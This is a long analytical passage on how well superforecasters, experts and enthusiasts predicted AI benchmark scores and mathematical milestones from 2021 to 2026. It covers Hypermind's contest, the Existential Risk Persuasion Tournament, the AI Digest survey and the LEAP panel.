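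Steinhardt considered whether the participants had done a poor job. The prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast. On some questions, Hypermind's interface limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. The best forecasters might also have stayed away, or found that skill in geopolitics was little help in forecasting AI.

Lifland had complained about the interface during the contest. Looking back, he thought there was a 40% chance that a freer choice of distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his range. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile, the value he thought the result had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Despite missing badly on both tests, he finished slightly above the middle of the 2022 ranking.

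Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. The group had a good track record, better pay than Hypermind's forecasters and a tool without Hypermind's limits. It still gave roughly a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3%, the 2022 result, by 2026.

AI researchers do not seem to have done better. In August 2021 Steinhardt found the forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond any AI system. This evidence is anecdotal, since hardly any researchers had put numbers on record, but it suggests that the error was widespread and had little to do with tournament habits. Hypermind's participants also had not qualified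 as superforecasters in the sense used by Tetlock's project, although later accounts often call them that.

### The second round

In July 2022, after a one-hour session with his research group, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he explains in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The best MATH score had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month since the test came out, and another year at that pace would take it to 85.1%. But progress on earlier benchmarks had often slowed after a big first gain, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He then added up the gains that seemed within reach, such as those from better ways of choosing among a model's many answers, and again arrived at 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress. Finally, he raised his forecast slightly because the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts,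 was higher.

The table gives the medians from July 2022.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind forecast for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus forecast | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt's forecast | 73% | 82% |
| Best score, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt scored the round in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. He judged the Metaculus crowd slightly better than himself, because it had expected a little more progress and his larger error was on MMLU. Hypermind did well on MATH, where its narrow range contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside its range.

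Extending the trend line without a discount would have missed MATH by 15.5 points, almost three times Hypermind's error and in the opposite direction. A test score cannot pass 100%, so its growth has to slow eventually, and Steinhardt's forecast was good largely because he allowed for that. On MMLU, existing results suggested that Hypermind's forecast was low, without any assumption about trends. Minerva was much better than the record holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla, on science and mathematics questions. Steinhardt calculated that a system that matched the better of the two in each area would already score 74.2%, and said publicly that Hypermind's 72.5% looked too low. Hypermind's forecasters had another month to change their forecast.

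The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran at about the same time but asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt compared its 2024 forecasts with those on Metaculus a year later. A well-judged 95th percentile should have about a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus put the chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile at about 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the tournament's AI experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, which Steinhardt attributes to their missing the Minerva result. They later raised it, but still gave the actual MATH and MMLU outcomes probabilities of only 9.3% and 7.2%.

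Steinhardt's ranking put Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking is based on only two questions, and he resolved them and ranked his own forecasts against the others. Judging the XPT against Metaculus also favours anyone who thinks like the Metaculus crowd. The low position of the XPT superforecasters is easier to trust because the later results support it.

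### What forecasters learned from the miss

Hypermind's error on MATH shrank from 37.6 points in the first round to 5.5 in the second, while its error on MMLU grew from 10.4 points to 13.9. The forecasters had clearly taken in the new scores, since after Minerva they raised their MATH forecast for June 2023 from the 21% they had given in 2021 to 64.1%. On MMLU, though, they expected a gain of 5 points in the coming year, after a gain of about 18 since the contest opened. The actual gain was 18.9. This resembles the forecaster who accepts the latest reading but underestimates the growth rate.

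One person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT suspected that Hypermind's plot of the current scores had led poorly informed forecasters to make lower forecasts. Nobody tested this idea. He also thought that Hypermind's participants knew less about the subject.

Steinhardt listed his past underestimates as a reason to raise his forecasts. He also checked his reasoning and found that he had named most of the sources of progress on MATH but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. An XPT participant cited the first contest as a warning against underestimating progress. Lifland moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

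Lifland also warned against drawing strong conclusions from two tests. An analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, published in July 2021 and described in Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too soon. MATH and MMLU are also not independent, since better language models raised the scores on both.

Neither test leaves much room for higher scores. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users for the best result by the start of 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. On MMLU, GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 was within four points of the estimated expert level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They add that test questions have leaked into training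 data, which can inflate scores.

The Metaculus crowd's final forecast for Barnett's question was 95%, almost exactly right. But users could revise their forecasts until the day the question closed, and by then even a forecast that assumed no further change would almost certainly have been within a few points.

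## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

The XPT covered far more than Hypermind's contest. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, asked superforecasters and subject experts the same questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, the answers to enough of the questions were known for a first assessment. Both groups had expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

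### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on particular threats or on threats to humanity in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the numbers. Two analysts classified the experts by their publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements.

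Earlier that year, Karger and colleagues had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and few short-run events are good stand-ins for long-run outcomes. The XPT's organisers tried to address this with two kinds of reward. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. They also offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, to learn whether these skills are an early sign of reliability about the distant future.

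Paying people to predict one another's answers has a weakness when most of them underestimate the same technology, because someone who shares that mistake can predict the others very well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That could mean good judges worry less, or that people with typical opinions find it easy to guess typical opinions.

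Participants first forecast alone. In the second stage, they joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued and forecast again. Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, after a fourth stage. Participants debated 59 questions, which the institute later counted as 172 in its analysis, presumably because many asked about several dates.

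Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's forecasts in four months of discussion. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

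Some participants later blamed the format. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such a complex subject. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems matter when interpreting the AI forecasts, because the superforecasters spent weeks in the same groups as people who expected faster progress and still finished with much lower forecasts.

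### The AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI capabilities. Two covered MATH and MMLU, the tests from Steinhardt's contest, and he had predicted in 2023 that the XPT's forecasts for both would prove too low. The third covered QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of how well a system understands long passages of text. The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group put on the actual outcome.

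| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters would give any exact test score a low probability, so these figures make most sense as the chance of a score at least that high, or a medal at least that early. On that reading, unbiased forecasts would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were well below 50%, and the superforecasters were much further below.

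How surprising the four results were together depends on how closely they were linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their separate probabilities, about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. But they were far from independent, because a better language model tends to do better on all of these tests. At the other extreme, if a single advance settled all four, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts.

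If the questions were independent, the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the questions were fully linked, which is probably closer to the truth, the results were less than four times as likely. Even then, they had only a 1 in 43 chance under the superforecasters' figures, which is a bad miss. The 1 in 12 chance under the experts' figures looks more like ordinary bad luck, though the experts' errors also ran in one direction.

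Some of the superforecasters' errors concerned the present. They had apparently missed the Minerva result at first, and their estimate of current AI spending was also low. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* lists current spending on training as $35 million according to the superforecasters, and as $60 million according to both the XPT's experts and Epoch. At 6.4% a year, the superforecasters' slowest growth rate, spending would rise from $35 million to about $58 million in eight years, still less than Epoch's figure for the starting year. At Epoch's slowest rate of 34%, it would rise from $60 million to about $620 million over the same period. The lower starting point accounts for a factor of 1.7 in this gap, and the lower growth rate for the remaining factor of 6.3.

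### Hydrogen and air capture

If superforecasters always leaned towards the status quo, they would have expected too little change in other technologies as well. Two tournament questions on climate technology allow a check. One asked about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the other asked how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in a year.

| Question, for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
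|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, dollars per kilogram | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 |
| Air capture, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters had expected and 2.1 times what the experts had expected. The forecasts for air capture were much further off, with the superforecasters' median 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times too high. If the machines were capturing no more in 2022 than in 2024, the amount captured would have had to double at least five times in a little over two years, or about every five months, to reach the superforecasters' median, and every four and a half months to reach the experts'. On the same assumption, a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

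So superforecasters can forecast very fast growth, and here they forecast it where it did not happen. This counts against the idea that their habits keep every forecast close to the present. It fits better with the milder claim that they expect less change than experts do. In all six cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Neither group showed much skill at predicting which technology was about to advance quickly.

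Two climate questions are a small sample, and both concern early-stage technologies whose plants still had to be financed and built. They are a weaker guide to technologies with a long measured record of growth, where forecasters can draw on a trend.

### Two simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Economists have long used such benchmarks. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, treats a rule that repeats the last level and a rule that repeats the last change as minimal standards for a forecaster. Both rules need only past data, so a forecaster who cannot beat them adds nothing to that data.

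Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither the no-change rule nor trend extrapolation. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, like moving from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

The institute's explanation for the rules' success gives critics of tournament habits less support than the result might suggest. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. A no-change rule scores perfectly whenever a rare event does not occur, as in Sempere's example of the 2% catastrophe.

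Both rules do about equally well on slow-moving quantities, since a trend that hardly rises and a flat line give nearly the same forecast. A useful comparison for fast technologies would include only the questions on which the two rules differ widely. The overall scores combine these with all the other questions, and the full set is mostly about subjects such as nuclear weapons and disease, where nobody expected exponential growth.

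The scores of simple rules also depend on what "trend" means. Zarnowitz's second rule repeats the last change, so it adds the same amount in each period. If a quantity has just risen from 1 to 4 in a year, that rule predicts 10 two years later, while a rule that repeats the last multiple predicts 64. The institute's summary says its own algorithm "simply extrapolated the current trend", which could mean either. Over two years, the choice makes little difference for a quantity that grows by 3% a year, but a very large one for a quantity that quadruples each year.

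A rough calculation on one question from each field shows how differently the trend and no-change rules can perform. Starting from Minerva's score on MATH, the trend line Steinhardt had considered would have reached 100% in 17 months. A trend rule capped at 100% would have predicted a perfect score by the end of 2024. The best result Metaculus counted by then was 94.8%, so the trend rule would have missed by about 5 points and the no-change rule by about 45. On air capture, the no-change rule would have been close to perfect, while the forecasters, who expected rapid growth, were off by a factor of 32 or more.

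The trend rule did well on MATH partly because scores cannot exceed 100%, and capping its impossible forecast of 137% made it a good one. Earlier, in June 2023, the same trend line was far too high.

The median did much better than individuals across the whole set of questions because some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors cancelled. Averaging cannot correct an error that most participants share, and on the AI questions most participants guessed too low, so the median was too low as well. The original Good Judgment Project had pushed its averages away from 50% to make them less cautious. For a question about a future score, the equivalent would be to push the forecast towards faster progress, which would have helped on AI and hurt on hydrogen.

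### Equal overall, different on AI

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy across the 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the XPT was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. General forecasting skill clearly helps over two years, even if it does not beat a simple rule.

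The overall tie is weak evidence of how the groups compared on AI, which only four of the 38 questions covered. If one group had been a standard deviation more accurate on those four and no better on the rest, its average would have improved by only about 0.1 standard deviations, less than the gap the institute found to be insignificant. The experts' advantage on AI could therefore be real without producing a significant overall difference. The superforecasters' greater accuracy on hydrogen and air capture would also offset part of it.

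It is not certain what gave the experts their advantage. Few of them specialised in AI, and on the spending questions the institute had so few AI specialists that it pooled them with other experts. The sample also leaned towards people already worried about AI. Of the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who join a tournament on human extinction because they expect powerful AI soon will give high forecasts for AI tests, and in 2022 high forecasts happened to be right. One reader of the 2023 results suggested that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might explain much of the gap between their views on risk and those of the superforecasters.

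Another of the institute's findings weakens this explanation. Participants who were most and least concerned about AI disagreed sharply about extinction but agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If worry alone had driven the forecasts for AI tests, the two groups should have disagreed more on such indicators too. Knowledge of the field therefore remains a reasonable explanation for part of the experts' advantage, but the data are not enough to estimate how large a part.

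### One start date

All the forecasts were made within the same few months, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI then received far more money and attention, and a forecaster who failed to foresee this would have been too low on every AI question. A lasting habit of underestimating AI would have produced the same pattern, so the two explanations are very hard to tell apart with a single start date. Forecasts made in several years would help, because one surprise should affect only some of them, while a habit should affect them all. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, which would provide more start dates, with organisers tracking each forecaster's accuracy.

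The XPT's forecasts also could not be revised after October 2022, so Good Judgment's objection to frozen forecasts applies to them. Under the original tournaments' rules, a superforecaster could have raised an MMLU forecast as soon as GPT-4's score came out in 2023. The result of the Olympiad question came nearly 33 months after the last possible revision, and incremental updating could neither help nor cause a lag in that time. The results bear mainly on the other two habits, since they show where forecasters started and how much change they allowed for.

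The first results also do not settle who is right about the distant future. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* had already warned that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods.

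The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. It includes the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Forecasters who were too optimistic about climate technology by 2024 may therefore turn out to have been early. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

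## Forecasts of AI test scores and mathematics, 2024 to 2026

The XPT's forecasts were all made in the months before ChatGPT came out. By the end of 2024, anyone who followed AI had seen scores on one test after another climb soon after the test's release, so forecasters had trends to extend and a base rate to use. Two later projects collected forecasts from people who had this information. In one, several hundred AI enthusiasts forecast about a year ahead. In the other, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast up to five years ahead, and later up to 15. On the one score that both groups forecast for the same date, the enthusiasts came much closer.

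### A survey of people who follow AI

The first project was a survey run by the website AI Digest. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that it was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 people, most of them through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents were therefore inclined to forecast fast progress before they looked at any particular test.

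They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of human experts. In SWE-bench Verified, a system repairs real faults in Python software. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. OSWorld covers simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. The last column gives the rise in the median forecast as a share of the actual rise.

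| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. A no-change forecast would have missed by 47 points on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld, so even the group's worst forecasts were far better. On SWE-bench Verified, however, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7%, while the survey was open, and the score rose only nine points from there. A forecast of no change from 71.7% would have done about as well as the median, which was seven points too high.

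Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. From these explanations, Epoch AI thinks some people missed on Cybench because they relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that does well at hacking competitions looks dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters reasoned that scores climb quickly through the steep part of an S-curve and predicted scores near 90%. It is unclear why progress stopped short of that, although all the models Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved only 87% of the problems.

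o3 also raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which makes the accurate forecast of 40% less impressive for those who answered late. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, had answered about a week before the announcement. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue, as most respondents were. She notes that this reverses the conventional wisdom, in which people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate practical usefulness, and that she felt she had made that more usual mistake in earlier years.

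Optimistic forecasts for FrontierMath could also be too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 users gave a median of 65.7% and put only a one in four chance on a score below 52%. Among AI Digest's respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Following AI closely did not guarantee a good forecast, but these groups' forecasts of test scores were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, whereas the XPT's errors on AI were all in the same direction.

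AI Digest also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act autonomously would, and both rose. The rating for biological, chemical and similar threats also rose, though the median forecast was only 30%. An event with a 30% chance is no great surprise, but Epoch AI found that respondents had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. It sees the same error in a 2025 study of forecasts about AI and biology, in which both superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much models could help. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, its work on the subject, in July 2025. As with MATH in 2021, forecasters had no long series of scores for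 this kind of ability to extend.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts in its first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists answer five or six questions roughly every month. For a quantity such as a test score, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the result should fall between those two percentiles half the time.

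Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters receive $1,000, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The institute shows everyone past values of each quantity before they answer. In the early rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Unlike the XPT, the panel produces forecasts from many start dates.

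As in the XPT, people with ties to effective altruism were more willing to take part, making up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who responded. Employees of leading AI laboratories were less willing, making up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, the results hardly changed.

In the first round, in the summer of 2025, panelists forecast the best score on FrontierMath. They saw that the record was 19%, from a test Epoch AI ran in April. The table compares their medians with a straight line through two scores, 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025, which rises about 1.8 points a month.

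| FrontierMath, end of year | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Straight line | 34% | 77% | 100% |

Superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'. The experts forecast 31%, almost ten points below the actual score of 40.7% at the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents had answered about half a year earlier, and their median was 40%. Part of the difference between the experts' and AI Digest's forecasts may come from the starting figure, because AI Digest's late respondents had seen OpenAI's 24% for o3, which was higher than Epoch AI's 19%. The typical expert's 75th percentile was 41.3%, so the result was still just inside the range.

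The longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. The typical expert had given a 25% chance of a score above 70% by the end of 2027, and the same chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030. For 2030, 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, had predicted 97% for that year.

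Epoch AI has since revised the test, as its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes, so the earliest and latest scores may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Neither fact seems enough to explain the 39-point gap between the experts' forecast for the end of 2027 and the score 15 months before that date.

A simple trend rule gives different forecasts depending on which trend the forecaster extends. The straight line gives about 50% for September 2026, which is also far too low. The other natural choice is an S-curve, on which the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant multiple over equal periods. The odds grew about 22-fold between June 2024 and April 2025. Continuing at that pace gives 77% for the end of 2025, almost twice the actual score,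 and 98% for September 2026, close to the actual score. Two data points are weak evidence for any curve, but every version of the trend gave a higher figure for 2027 than the experts did.

In their written explanations, panelists with high forecasts and those with low forecasts both used ideas taught in tournament training. Those with high forecasts often relied on a reference class of earlier tests. One cited MATH, where scores rose from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and another pointed to GPQA, a hard science test from late 2023 that AI systems had mastered in just under two years. Those with low forecasts commonly thought that the fastest progress was over and that the S-curve was about to flatten. Others argued that FrontierMath was a special case because its makers designed it to reach the limits of human ability, or that AI companies had little reason to care about it.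 The base rate favoured fast progress, and the forecasters who set it aside did so because of features of this test.

Hendrycks and colleagues had given similar reasons in 2021 for treating MATH as an exception. Since that argument failed on MATH, forecasters should probably require stronger evidence before accepting it again.

### A test with 15 problems

The panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the test's hard problems would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

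A reader commented under that report that the hard set then had only 15 problems, and that each of the four best models had solved one. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was worth almost seven points, so anyone who expected the record to double within a year would have answered about 13%, close to the expert median.

Some of the jump could be luck. If a model had an independent 14% chance of solving each problem, it would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and several companies were testing models at once. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. The same model would solve eight or more less than one time in 2,000. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but less than half the best score at the end of 2025.

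The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the panel as a whole has since become more optimistic. In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a first-round question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies. The average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. The superforecasters had started lower and moved almost twice as far, so they were not especially reluctant to change their minds. Of the two groups combined, 15% raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered them by that much, whereas a strong bias would have led to revisions mostly in one direction. In the same survey, the panel's median forecasts for the length of task AI would complete by the end of 2026 were nearly out of date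 before the survey closed.

### Unsolved mathematics

The seven Millennium Prize Problems, unlike test problems, had no known solutions when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, by the time AI researchers began forecasting when machines would solve another.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of these, which points to about 2050, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports. In the next survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median of about 2054, according to Todd. The expected date was now about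 four years later, even though scores on mathematics tests had risen steeply between the surveys. The two samples differ, so the shift may mean little, but it does not suggest that researchers were catching up with the trend.

Forecasters on Metaculus expected an earlier date. On the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 users gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI system to solve one independently and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. They gave about a 26% chance of this happening before 2030.

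In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, the bottom quarter gave 10% or less and the top quarter gave at least 50%.

Many panelists with low forecasts cited the fact that mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years, a base rate of 4% a year. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explained his own reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

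| Probability of a solution by | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution per 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The experts' median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost equal the historical rate at which anyone solved any of the problems. This may be a coincidence, since people like round numbers. But a panel that expected AI to speed up mathematics considerably by 2030 should have given forecasts above the rate from a period when AI was no help.

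Mayland thought the base rate was, if anything, too generous, since the problems were about a century old on average. He still doubled the panel's figure for 2030, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was a serious source or exaggerating. He also suspected that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it. The tournament method should work this way, with forecasters starting from a base rate and adjusting it substantially for strong evidence.

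On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof by an internal AI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations give infinite values, in a finite time. It also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as massive, though not without controversy. Hassabis's forecast was only about two months too early, although a rival company solved the problem first.

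The proof surprised the model's developers. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI put the model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on September 1, and as many as 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. Brown and his colleagues weren't superforecasters and had ample information about the model, so their surprise is hard to attribute to tournament habits.

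The controversy is over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was made public, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models. The episode is relevant to the forecasts because it shows that AI was close to "substantially assisting" with this kind of mathematics by more than one route.

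According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had already made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026, for example on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October. He had forecast a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027. He writes that one of his mistakes was expecting a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and truly new insights.

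Mayland found that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 cannot meet those conditions before September 2028, so LEAP's question will resolve as no for 2027. A forecaster who said 2% for 2027 will receive a Brier penalty of 0.0008, and one who said 10% a penalty of 0.02. If the institute recognises the proof by 2030, Mayland's 40% will receive a penalty of 0.72 and the panel's 20% a penalty of 1.28. But the institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and with a similar delay the lower forecast would score better.

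Mayland therefore earned a good score on 2027 by reading the rules carefully, but everyone who gave a low figure for that year will also score well without having foreseen the proof. Accuracy on such questions depends as much on forecasting the Clay institute's procedures as on forecasting AI.

### When AI would match the superforecasters

The panel also made forecasts about AI replacing human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, on which AI systems predict real events. Some questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Because people and AI systems answer different questions at different times, the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. The superforecasters' score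 comes from answers they gave in July 2024.

At first AI systems were well behind human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public once ranked second on the leaderboard, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as AI systems overtook them. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted the statistician Nate Silver's prediction that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters with the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction of one to two years.

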